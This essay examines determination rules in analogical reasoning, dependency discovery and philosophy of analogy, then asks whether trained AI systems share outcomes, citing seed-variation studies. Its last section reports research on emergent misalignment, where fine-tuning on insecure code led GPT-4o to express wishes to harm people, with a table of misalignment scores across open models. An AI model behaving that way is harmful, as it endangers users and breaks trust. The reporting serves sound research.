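The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose cases and ask for their outcomes, which are called membership queries. *Learning from Queries and Examples with Tree-Structured Bias* (Tadepalli, 1993) gave an algorithm that combines these queries with random examples. *Learning from Examples and Membership Queries with Structured Determinations* (Tadepalli and Russell, 1998) extended the approach to other kinds of function at the junctions.

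As in a controlled experiment, the learner holds smoke and heat constant and varies the door and the arming of the system to find out how those two affect the siren. She has to hold smoke and heat at levels that indicate no fire, because a fire sets off the siren whether the door is open or closed, and the experiment fails.

She can find suitable values from two cases with different outcomes. Suppose the siren sounded when the door was open, the system was armed and there was no smoke or heat. On another day it stayed silent when the door was closed, the system was armed and there was smoke but no heat. She starts from the first case and changes one branch of the tree at a time to match the second. She first closes the door, changing nothing else, and the siren is silent. This shows that the burglary branch controls the siren when there is no smoke or heat, so she keeps the house free of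 both and tries all four combinations of door and arming. If closing the door had made no difference, the fire branch would have had to account for the change in outcome, and she could have studied that branch with the door closed and the system armed.

These experiments don't show whether the hidden burglary signal is "on" or "off" at a given moment, since the siren could depend on either. She doesn't need to know this to predict the siren. She may also miss a branch that almost never makes a difference, but that mistake would have little effect on her predictions.

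Tadepalli tested the method with a program called TSB. According to Mahadevan and Tadepalli, its predictions were almost always correct for trees with a few dozen nodes, and it did not need many examples or queries. ID3, a standard program that builds decision trees without prior knowledge, reached at most 75% accuracy on the same data. The functions in this test had the structure that the programmers gave TSB, so the comparison shows the value of a correct tree but doesn't test what happens when the tree is wrong.

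Tadepalli and Russell also found that their method needs a tree, in which each feature feeds into only one junction. If the burglary and fire branches both depended on whether the power is on, the learner could no longer vary one branch while holding the other constant. Some small networks of this kind can still be learned. In general, however, queries are not enough, because people can build a secure cipher from many simple steps connected in a known pattern, with the key hidden in what some of the steps do. An efficient way to learn every such network would also recover the cipher's behaviour.

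### Searching for an unknown rule

So far the learner has known which features determine the outcome. Mahadevan and Tadepalli argue that she can't always learn this from examples. Suppose a subject is too hard to learn without being given a certain rule, but easy to learn with it. If the rule were easy to learn from examples, she could learn it first and then the subject, so the subject would not be too hard after all. Having a teacher tell her the rule doesn't avoid the problem, because the teacher then has to supply the missing information.

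A weaker assumption may be enough, however. Someone who does not know that nationality determines language may still believe that some single feature or small set of features does. She can then look for the smallest set that fits the examples.

The search starts with the empty set, which fits only if the outcome is always the same. It then tries every single feature, every pair and so on, rejecting a set as soon as it finds two cases that agree on every feature in the set but have different outcomes. In the database that Davies and Russell used, the people with a recorded language were Giuseppe, an Italian man who is six feet tall, and Jill, a British woman who is 5′10″. They differ in nationality, sex and height, so each fits the data equally well as the determinant of language. If the next person is an Italian woman who speaks Italian, the search can reject sex, because she and Jill are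 both women but speak different languages. A six-foot British man who speaks English then rules out height, leaving only nationality.

Hussein Almuallim and Thomas Dietterich built this search into a program called FOCUS in 1991. They showed that the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Natarajan's formula gives the same picture. Suppose that three unknown features determine a yes-or-no outcome:

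| Number of features to choose from | Possible sets of three | Number of examples that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the right ones are known) | 1 | 86 |
| 10 | 120 | 134 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 206 |
| 1,000 | 166 million | 275 |

A learner that doesn't know which three of 1,000 features matter therefore needs fewer than 200 additional examples. The search grows much faster, as the middle column shows. With 100 features and a determinant of ten, there would be about 17 trillion sets of the right size.

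Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig include a version of this search in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Their program finds the smallest consistent set of features and passes only those to an ordinary decision-tree learner. On random data with 16 features, of which five mattered, it learned faster than the decision-tree learner alone.

Fitting the examples is weak evidence for a rule when there are few of them. Suppose the outcome is a coin toss, unrelated to any of ten random yes-or-no features. With 20 examples, there is about a 2% chance that some set of three features fits perfectly. But the expected number of sets of four that fit is about 0.9, so a learner that considers up to four features will often find a rule where none exists. With 40 examples, the expected number of sets of four that fit falls below one in 100,000.

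A wrong entry causes the opposite problem. If a clerk records one Briton's native language as Italian, the search rejects the true rule about nationality and starts adding other features until it has separated that person from all other Britons. Jyrki Kivinen and Heikki Mannila therefore proposed ways to measure how far a table is from obeying a functional dependency. Their measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that a table contains 100 Britons, of whom 99 speak English and one, because of the clerk's mistake, speaks Italian:

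- The share of ordered pairs that violate the rule is about 2%. The pairs at fault are those that combine the wrong entry with one of the other 99.
- The share of people who belong to at least one such pair is 100%.
- The share of people whose removal would make the rule true is 1%.

Programs that use such measures can accept a rule with a few exceptions. TANE, an influential program from 1999, searches for exact and approximate dependencies by testing small sets of features before larger ones. Once it has found that nationality determines language, it doesn't need to test nationality together with height, because adding a feature can't make a true rule false.

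### Why features with many values look like determinants

A search for the smallest consistent set of features will select a unique identifier if the data includes one, because that feature alone is enough to fit all the data. George John, Ron Kohavi and Karl Pfleger made this objection to FOCUS in 1994. Given a table of patients that includes their social security numbers, they argued, the program would select the number as the only feature it needs for a diagnosis, and would then be unable to diagnose a new patient.

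A feature can appear to determine an outcome by chance even when some people share the same value. If 100 people have 95 different heights, there are few chances to find two people with the same height but different outcomes. For an outcome as random as a coin toss, a feature with K different values among N people fits perfectly with probability 1/2^(N−K). For these heights, the probability is 1/32, so a table with 32 such columns would contain about one false determinant on average.

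Approximate measures have the same weakness. One of them, called pdep, picks a random row of the table, then picks a row at random from those with the same value of the determinant, and reports the probability that the two have the same outcome. It is close to Davies's uniformity, but it weights groups by their size and lets the same row come up twice. The second difference matters because a row always agrees with itself. In a table of 100 people, half of them with each of two outcomes, an irrelevant feature can be expected to score as follows:

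| Different values of the feature | Expected score of an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

Davies's measure compares two different people, so its average doesn't rise in this way. But with 50 groups of two, it uses only 50 comparisons, and with 100 groups of one, there are no pairs to compare.

Mandros, Boley and Vreeken (2017), in *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies*, correct for this. Their score is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that a feature removes, minus an estimate of the share it would appear to remove by chance if there were no real dependence. In their tests, the corrected score was nearly unbiased for both strong and weak dependencies, and its estimates varied only a little more than those of the uncorrected score.

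A later comparison, *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2023), suggests that such a correction can go too far. The researchers generated tables with and without a real dependency, and varied how close the determinant came to being unique. As it came closer, most measures, including pdep, scored the tables without a dependency almost as high as the others. The corrected score of Mandros and colleagues instead fell towards zero for the tables with a real dependency. In both cases, the scores no longer distinguished the two kinds of table.

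I would not blame the measures alone for this.

When almost no two rows share a value, the table contains very little evidence about whether the rule is true, whatever formula is used to measure it. Support has to come from outside the table, such as the knowledge that the passport office gives each number to only one person.

The comparison also varied how lopsided the outcome was, and found that pdep and several other measures become worse at recognizing real dependencies when one outcome is much more common than the others. Uniformity has the same problem with a common outcome such as right-handedness. A measure called μ⁺ corrects for this by rescaling pdep so that the score expected by chance is zero. The comparison did not find μ⁺ to be biased by nearly unique determinants.

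John, Kohavi and Pfleger preferred the more direct check of testing each set of features on held-out cases, which the program did not use for learning. Social security numbers fail this test because new patients have new numbers. This is still the usual safeguard when people select features for a learning program. It protects against rules that fit by luck, but only for new cases that resemble the held-out ones.

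### Dependency discovery in 2026

Database researchers now do most of the research on finding determinations, which they use to clean and organize data. Large tables can contain so many dependencies that a complete list is of little use, so much recent work concerns which ones to keep. Wan and Han (2026), in *Redundancy-Driven Top-k Functional Dependency Discovery*, rank dependencies by redundancy and look only for the top few. An entry is redundant if the rule and the other rows already imply it, as the rule about nationality and Jill's row imply that Jack speaks English. Ranking by redundancy therefore favours rules that can support an inference from one case to another. A rule based on passport number would rank last, since it never makes an entry redundant. The same researchers cover rules with exceptions in *Top-k Approximate Functional Dependency Discovery* (2026), while *Auto-Relate*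 (2026) uses statistical tests to separate reliable relationships from accidental ones.

*Strength Is Not Value* (2026) distinguishes how nearly a dependency holds from how useful it is for finding errors. The difference is clearest when almost every row has a different determinant value. The dependency then has hardly any exceptions, but if an entry is mistyped, there is usually no other row with the same determinant value to compare it with.

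The logic of approximate rules is also unsettled. For exact rules, nationality determines language and currency together whenever it determines each of them separately. *Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2026) points out that Väänänen's earlier axioms overlooked how this changes when rules may have errors. Suppose that in a table of 100 people, the language rule and the currency rule would each become true if we removed five people. If the same five emigrants are the exceptions to both rules, removing them is enough for the combined rule too, but if the exceptions are ten different people, all ten have to be removed. The two error rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so a program that combines approximate rules has to track who the exceptions are, or assume the worst and add the errors together.

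## Whether an inference from a determination rule is still an analogy

Some philosophers who study analogy object that using a determination rule to fill in Jack's native language is deduction rather than analogy. The label doesn't affect how well a program that does this works.

### Deduction from an uncertain rule

Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, object that Davies and Russell make analogy purely deductive. People are rarely certain of a determination rule, and they withdraw conclusions when they learn more, whereas adding a premise to a deduction never undoes its conclusion. For example, someone who infers that Jack speaks English because Jill does will change her mind if she hears that he grew up in Poland.

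Walliser and colleagues keep the determination rule but treat it as a hypothesis that a person believes to some degree. In their example, Bjorn and Anna are Swedish students at Australian universities, and Bjorn speaks fluent English. A person who is fairly confident that nationality and level of study determine how well people speak a language should become equally confident that Anna speaks fluent English.

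Weitzenfeld's account already contains a reply. He called the reasoning "apodeictic", or necessarily valid, and put the uncertainty in its premise. On this view, the news about Jack's childhood casts doubt on the rule but does not affect the validity of the inference. This seems right, because a valid argument can have doubtful premises. *Taking Analogical Inference Seriously* (1986) applies Weitzenfeld's account to Darwin, who compared natural selection with the way breeders select animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin wrote that this comparison and his other background evidence made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". A deductive argument can give its conclusion such weak support if its premise is barely probable.

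Logic also limits how far doubt about the rule can spread. If the reasoner is certain of the facts about both cases, the rule implies the conclusion, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the rule:

Pr(Q(T)) ≥ Pr(rule)

Walliser and colleagues treat the probability of the conclusion as equal to the probability of the rule, but the conclusion may be true even if the rule is false. Suppose somebody who has heard Bjorn speak is 80% sure of the rule, and thinks Anna would have a 50% chance of being fluent if the rule were false. That person should be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% sure that Anna is fluent.

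The inequality also limits how sure someone can be of a rule when they doubt its conclusion. When Davies read Thomson's argument about the violinist, he might have been 90% sure that abortion was wrong in the case she described. He could then have been at most 10% sure of any rule that, together with his verdict on the violinist, implied that abortion was permissible in that case.

Some uncertainty can't be put into the premise this way. Someone who is 80% sure that all compatriots share a language is unsure of the premise. But if they are sure that 80% of pairs of compatriots share a language, the inference from one person to the next is only probable, even if they are certain of every premise. Davies's uniformity is a probability of this second kind, so the statistical version of his theory isn't deductive.

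Walliser and colleagues also argue that nobody could learn a decision rule, such as that either all gold objects resist acid or none do. Each gold object tested refutes one half of the rule and supports the other, so the tests lead people to believe that all gold resists acid, not that either all of it does or none does. Walliser and colleagues think people instead learn a rule that covers many groups, such as that a car's model determines its price range. They misread Davies and Russell when they conclude that the two overlooked this difference. The rule that Davies and Russell recommend is a functional dependency, and Russell had already used the cars in Japan to show why a decision rule needs support from a broader one.

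People mostly use the word "analogy" for comparisons between unlike things. Inferring the colour of your canary from the colour of mine sounds like ordinary induction, while inferring that an aeroplane can fly because it has wings like a canary sounds like analogy. Walliser and colleagues argue that the two inferences have the same form. They sound different because "canary" already names what the two birds share, whereas "aeroplane" doesn't name the wings it shares with a canary.

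A determination rule can also cover two very different things, but only if somebody finds a description that fits both. Lungs take oxygen from air and gills take it from water, so a rule about both would have to concern organs that extract oxygen. Finding this description may be the hardest part of the analogy, and the rule doesn't help with it. Once somebody has found it, the inference still draws its information from a similar case, which is a good reason to keep calling it an analogy.

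### Whether analogies hide a general premise

Philosophers of argument disagree about whether ordinary analogies depend on an unstated general premise. *The Paradox of Analogy* (Botting, 2012) reviews the dispute and discusses a legal case described by Kaptein. A passenger on a river steamboat woke to find money missing from his cabin. No precedent covered steamboats, but innkeepers were liable for such losses, and the court decided that a steamboat was similar enough to an inn.

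Bruce Waller holds that such an argument is a deduction with an unstated premise, for example that anyone who offers lodging for the night owes guests a duty of care. Trudy Govier objects that this premise makes the comparison with the inn redundant. She adds that speakers often can't formulate the premise, or would find it more doubtful than the conclusion. Kaptein notes that the ruling about inns fits any number of principles, including the absurd one that innkeepers are liable for anything that happens to their guests.

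Waller replied that anyone who calls two cases relevantly similar must have some rule in mind, however vague, and that people refine the rule and their verdicts together. Govier accepted that people may do this, but pointed out that it happens after the argument, so the finished rule can't be what the speaker meant.

A determination rule would give Waller a better premise. The court could have assumed only that either all businesses offering lodging are liable for thefts from guests' rooms or none are. It would then have needed the ruling about inns to find out which, so the inn would no longer be redundant. This comes close to an analysis by Marcello Guarini, who sides with Govier. He holds that in an analogy we first establish that two cases deserve the same treatment, and then learn from the source what that treatment is.

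Govier's point about what speakers mean still holds, since the judges may not have had this rule in mind either. *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* still opposes adding a general premise, and says an analogy should be assessed mainly by how significant the similarities and differences are. Botting agrees that speakers often don't rely on such a premise, but he classes these arguments as induction. He also worries that Govier's position may be incoherent, because a speaker who mentions some shared features and leaves out others must already have some idea which are relevant.

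Govier seems to be right about what speakers have in mind. But Davies and Russell were asking what would justify the conclusion, and a speaker's conclusion is justified only if something connects lodging with liability, whether or not she can say what it is.

### Analogies for which nobody has a rule

People often turn to analogy because they don't have a rule. Schaumann saw that meperidine made the tails of mice curve, as morphine did. To deduce that it relieves pain, he would have needed a rule such as "either all drugs with this effect relieve pain or none do." But morphine was the only other drug known to have the effect, so the rule had no instances apart from the source itself and would have failed Russell's external evidence requirement.

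Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, concludes that determination rules don't justify analogies in general. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to discover reactions that no theory predicted, so they can't list everything that might be relevant. Finding and defending a rule would be at least as hard as defending the original analogy.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, sets a lower standard. He requires a clear connection in the source between the projected property and other features. The features essential to this connection are the critical factors. The target must share at least one critical factor and must not be known to lack any. If these conditions are met, the conclusion is plausible, meaning that it is worth investigating.

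In his example, a mathematician knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, and wonders whether the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have the same total length. If two adjacent sides of a rectangle add up to c and one of them is x, the area is x(c − x), which is largest when x = c/2. This proof uses formulas for perimeter and area and a theorem from calculus, all of which have counterparts for boxes. The conjecture about the cube is therefore worth trying to prove, and it is true.

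To justify his criteria, Bartha imagines an earlier time when the mathematician knew no more about rectangles than she now knows about boxes. She should not have dismissed the square then, because she might later come to take it seriously, as she in fact did. She is now in the same position with boxes, so she should not dismiss the cube either. Bartha admits in his encyclopedia entry that this argument may justify too many analogies.

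Judges are in a slightly better position than Schaumann. A judge who follows precedent already accepts that cases with the same legally relevant facts should have the same outcome. This is a determination claim, but it doesn't specify which facts are relevant, and lawyers spend much of their time arguing about that.

Davies answers the whole objection in the subtitle of his 1988 chapter, "Normative Criteria for Generalization and Reasoning by Analogy". He was setting a standard for sound conclusions, and people can fall short of a standard without refuting it. Walliser and colleagues reply similarly to Bartha, arguing that a rule nobody knows still shows what an argument would need. To infer from life on Earth that Mars may have life, one has to assume that gravity, surface temperature and distance from the sun determine whether a planet has life. Nobody knows this, so the analogy is only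 a reason to look for life on Mars before looking on Pluto.

This standard gives the right result for Schaumann, who had a good reason to test meperidine but not yet to prescribe it. Votsis, in *Modelling Analogical Reasoning*, describes a case in which acting on resemblance alone can be fatal. *Ligularia fischeri* is edible, but *Caltha palustris*, which looks very much like it, is poisonous. Every year several people in Korea mistake the poisonous plant for the edible one and are poisoned. Resemblance to the edible plant is a good reason to send an unfamiliar plant to a laboratory. Before eating it, a person needs a rule, such as that species determines edibility, and must be sure that the plant belongs to the edible species.

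But giving this reply also means conceding a good deal. If a chemist has a thousand untested compounds and they all fail the standard, she can't use it to decide which one to try first. She can at least use Bartha's criteria to exclude the compounds that lack a critical factor.

### Differences between cases

According to textbooks, an analogy is weaker the more the two cases differ. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, and many later writers have tried to balance one against the other. A determination rule requires no such balancing, because any difference in the determinant blocks the inference and no other difference affects it.

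This is often an advantage. Bob doesn't need to worry that Sue's car is a different colour from his. Walliser and colleagues describe a debate in which one person calls Bruges the Venice of the north because of its canals, and another gives the title to Antwerp because it was a great economic centre. Neither city is more like Venice in general. Which differences matter depends on whether the question is about canals or trade.

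If a critic finds a difference that does matter, the reasoner can add it to the determinant. English courts have done something similar. In 1932, the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer had a duty of care partly because the consumer had no opportunity to examine the contents. A court later extended this principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The determinant should therefore include the opportunity to examine the product, but not whether the product is a bottle or a lift.

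A lawyer can also escape any precedent by adding enough facts to the determinant, since no two cases are identical. To justify adding a fact, she needs a reason why it matters that doesn't depend on the result she wants. There is such a reason in the crane case, because a person who knows about a danger has a chance to avoid it.

A further problem is that some differences make a conclusion more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than today, which makes ancient Mars less similar to Antarctica but a better candidate for life, because freezing temperatures hinder life. If the determinant includes temperature, ancient Mars does not match the source, so the rule implies nothing about it.

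Bob would have the same problem if Sue's car had 10,000 more miles on it than his. His rule would no longer apply, although he could still expect at least her $3,500. If he knew that dealers deduct about $300 for every 10,000 miles, he could expect $3,800. But then he would need to know something about *how* mileage affects price, and a determination rule was attractive because he could use it without knowing that.

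Adding variables is therefore only a partial answer, because it accounts for overlooked differences but doesn't show in which direction a difference should shift the conclusion, or how far.

Bartha's criteria don't weigh differences in the critical factors either. They depart from a determination rule mainly in how they treat what the reasoner doesn't know:

| What the reasoner knows about the target | With a determination rule | By Bartha's criteria |
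|---|---|---|
| It matches the source on every critical factor | The conclusion follows | The conclusion is plausible |
| It matches on some factors, and the others are unknown | Nothing follows | The conclusion is plausible |
| It differs on one critical factor | Nothing follows | The analogy fails |

### Norton's facts of analogy

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) doubts that any general criteria can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that each analogical inference depends on a local fact about the two cases, the "fact of analogy", which scientists have to establish by investigation.

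Galileo noticed bright points on the dark part of the moon that grew and joined the advancing edge of the sunlight. For Norton, the fact of analogy is that the moon's moving dark patches, like shadows on Earth, are shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight. Given this, geometry alone shows that the bright points are high places, and Galileo calculated that the highest was about four miles high. Norton remarks that Galileo could have compared the moon to a person turning towards a lantern instead of to the Earth, since the person's nose catches the light before the rest of the face.

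This fact of analogy is not a determination rule in Davies and Russell's sense. It already implies what the bright points are, so the source adds no information and the inference fails the test of non-redundancy, which Norton doesn't impose.

The two ideas come closer in the Reynolds analogy, which engineers use for fluids flowing through tubes. Friction with the wall takes momentum from a hot gas, and a cooler wall takes heat from it. The analogy treats the two processes as having the same mechanism, which leads to the equation:

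f/8 = St

Here f is the friction factor, which measures the loss of momentum, and St is the Stanton number, which measures the transfer of heat. Engineers can find f fairly easily from the drop in pressure, then calculate St, which is much harder to measure. If f is 0.02, for example, St is 0.0025. Engineers' measurements show that the equation is only roughly true for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

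Bartha interprets this fact of analogy as a determination rule. It is one, because f determines St, but the equation also specifies how. If an engineer knew only that tubes with the same f have the same St, she would have to measure the heat transfer in one tube before she could infer it for another. The fact of analogy would then be the kind of rule that Davies and Russell had in mind.

Norton's rejection of universal schemas doesn't count against determination rules, because although Davies and Russell give a general form for the argument, whether nationality determines language is a question of fact. Norton also accepts that an inference can be deductive if the reasoner accepts the fact of analogy without reservation, and that all the risk then lies in accepting that fact. This is very close to Weitzenfeld's view.

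Another of Norton's cases shows why overall similarity is a poor guide to which projections will hold. In the 1930s, physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Blatt and Weisskopf, in a textbook on nuclear physics, listed similarities and differences but judged the model by comparing its predictions with measurements. The model predicted energy levels that were too far apart, but it correctly predicted when a nucleus becomes liable to split. This depends on Z²/A, where Z is the number of protons and A the number of protons and neutrons together. The limit is about 42, and uranium-238, at 92²/238 ≈ 36, is not far below it. The same resemblance supported one projection and not the other, as with the price and the colour of John's Mustang.

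Bartha agrees that Norton's theory works for Galileo, because optics gave Galileo independent support for the fact of analogy. But Bartha argues that in many other cases researchers hope to discover this fact. In the 19th century, some physicists compared the light from hydrogen with the sound of a tuning fork, and expected to find whole-number ratios between the light's frequencies. Apart from the analogy, they had no evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. Archaeologists have likewise used the religious and hallucinogenic meaning of images among the San people of southern Africa to interpret similar European cave images that are more than 20,000 years old. A generalization about all humans would be too broad to believe, and it is unclear what narrower one would cover both groups.

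On Norton's theory, these inferences have no warrant. Bartha thinks they were reasonable when people made them, although the comparison with tuning forks eventually failed. He accepts that almost every analogy that turns out to be right leads to a fact that covers both cases. For rectangles and boxes, that fact is a theorem that holds in any number of dimensions, and a mathematician who has proved it no longer needs to reason from rectangles to boxes.

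His criticism also applies to determination rules, because a reasoner needs the rule before she can draw the conclusion. But the alternative he defends gives only a reason to investigate. The physicists were entitled to look for whole-number ratios, but not to rely on finding them.

### Uniform concepts

Votsis tries to recover a general criterion from one of Norton's own examples. We can infer that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C from the fact that some do, but we can't infer in the same way that all wax melts at 91 °C. Bismuth is an element, and all samples of it share the internal structure that fixes the melting point, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

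Votsis concludes that an analogy is better the more relevantly uniform its concepts are, meaning that the things a concept covers should be alike in the properties that determine the projected property. In Davies and Russell's terms, internal structure determines melting point, and samples of bismuth match in structure while samples of wax often don't. Votsis also requires that the determining properties include nothing superfluous, which excludes trivial determinants such as the colour of Smirdley's shirt.

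The criterion is the same in every field, but Votsis grants that people have to discover which concepts meet it. Someone who has melted one lump of an unfamiliar substance can't tell from its name whether it is more like bismuth or wax. Even "paraffin wax" is too broad, because its melting point varies considerably. Physicists had a similar problem with neutrinos, which turned out to be of three types, only one of which produces electrons when it interacts with matter. Physicists took about seven decades to propose and confirm all three. Before that, an inference from one neutrino to another could go wrong even though both had the same name.

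## What a determination claim about trained AI would have to say

Trained AI systems might be like samples of bismuth, which share whatever fixes their melting point, or like samples of wax, which don't. Which they resemble may differ from one outcome to another. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who train several models in nearly the same way and compare the results.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The form of the function is its architecture. Training starts from random parameters, which are set by a number called the random seed. The seed often also sets the order of the training text. A program feeds text into the model, measures how far the model's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) are from the actual text, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce this error, called the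 loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this first stage, called pretraining, as training a predictor on a very large body of data. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

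### Four requirements

Suppose someone has observed another kind of system, such as an animal species or a company, and wants to infer that a trained AI system shares one of its properties. She needs a determination rule, under which any two members of some population that match in the determinant also match in the outcome. She has to supply four things.

She needs a population that contains both the source and the target. If the rule covers only language models, she cannot use it to infer anything about them from observations of wolves. She also cannot define a population of only the two systems she is comparing, because the rule would then have no instances other than that pair.

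Both systems must share the determinant, and the term for it must mean the same thing when applied to each. A dog's reward for sitting is a biscuit, which the dog eats. A language model's reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters, and the model usually doesn't receive it as input. "Was rewarded for obedience" may therefore describe two quite different processes.

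The outcome has to be defined for both things being compared. Training loss can't be the outcome in a comparison between dogs and language models, because dogs have no training loss. "Keeps promises when nobody is checking" could apply to both a person and a model if somebody specifies which observations would count. The outcome also has to be specific when both things are AI models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, so two models that are each misaligned 20% of the time may differ in whether they deceive people.

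Finally, she needs evidence from other members of the population, because under Russell's external evidence requirement the source can't be the only support for the rule. Even three randomly chosen groups of systems that all fit the rule would be weak evidence, since up to 63% of all groups could still be exceptions.

### From "an optimizing process shaped it" to the random seed

A determinant can be so coarse that the determination rule is false, or so fine that no source shares the target's value. "An optimizing process shaped it" is about as coarse as a determinant can be. It covers people, dogs, language models, spam filters and aircraft wings that engineers have refined by computer. This provides many sources, but they all have the same value of the determinant. The rule is therefore a decision rule, which holds only if everything that an optimizing process shaped has the outcome or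 none of it does. The rule fails for conversation, because a language model can hold one and a spam filter can't.

At the other extreme, the determinant consists of the architecture, data, objective and random seed. If it also includes the software and hardware, a second run carries out the same calculation and ends with the same parameters. The rule is then true for the same reason that a program's input determines its output. But like the rule about passport numbers, it has hardly any use, because the only other systems that match are copies.

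A company that tests a model before release can project the results to all the copies it runs for customers, as long as the copies receive the same kinds of input. People have no such copies. But the company's next model will have a different architecture or different training data, so no earlier model will match it.

The obvious candidate for a better determinant is one step coarser than the finest and includes everything except the seed. By monotonicity, removing a property from the determinant never makes a false rule true. So if two runs with the same architecture, data and objective differ in some outcome, no coarser description that fits both runs, including "an optimizing process shaped it", can determine that outcome either.

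### Identical training with different seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of a small final component.

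On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs, and on 72% of the pairs the runs were either all right or all wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences that are hard to judge by looking for shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, the worst run scored 0% and the best 66.2%. An observer who knew one run's score would have known very little about another's. But the runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of these unfamiliar sentences. Most of the variation came from the sixth, where all the words of the second sentence appear in the first but the first does not imply the second.

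A year later, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of such results. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Seemingly irrelevant details, such as the random seed, then determine which model it returns.

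They tested this on image recognition by training 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the seed, and fine-tuning 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained model. They tested both groups on ordinary photographs, on heavily distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

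| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones.

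How well the training procedure determines the outcome depends on how finely we describe the outcome. All 50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but two of them gave different answers for 16% of those photographs and 51% of the ones in ObjectNet. In Davies's terms, the uniformity of individual answers was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.49 on ObjectNet. For BiT it was 0.94 and 0.75.

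These models are small and old by current standards. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same variation in more recent language models. Training a large model from scratch dozens of times costs too much, so they took two models from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced some of the final parameters with random values and trained each model further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

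When 10% of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two clusters. In some runs, the model scored close to 0% on a multiple-choice test because it never learned to answer in the required format, while in the others it scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format in all 80 runs with the same data. The smaller model also learned it in every run when multiple-choice questions made up more than 20% of the data.

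The same recipe therefore determines this outcome at one size but not at another. In Baltag and van Benthem's terms, the dependence is local. A single run of the smaller model would not have revealed the second cluster, and in most studies of how performance changes with size, researchers train only one model at each size.

There is some evidence that larger models become more alike in general. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token. The models became more similar early in training, then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but the smallest never did. Models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that training determines a model's behaviour best where it has the most data.

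### The same fine-tuning on different models

Researchers rarely repeat the training of the largest models, but they often apply the same fine-tuning to several of them. Many have studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated questions. The first known case was in OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose answers expressed a wish to harm people after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code.

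Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated this on 12 open models, with two seeds each. They fine-tuned one version of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code for comparison. Each version completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the version trained on insecure code scored than the one trained on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

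| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven other models | No significant effect | No significant effect |

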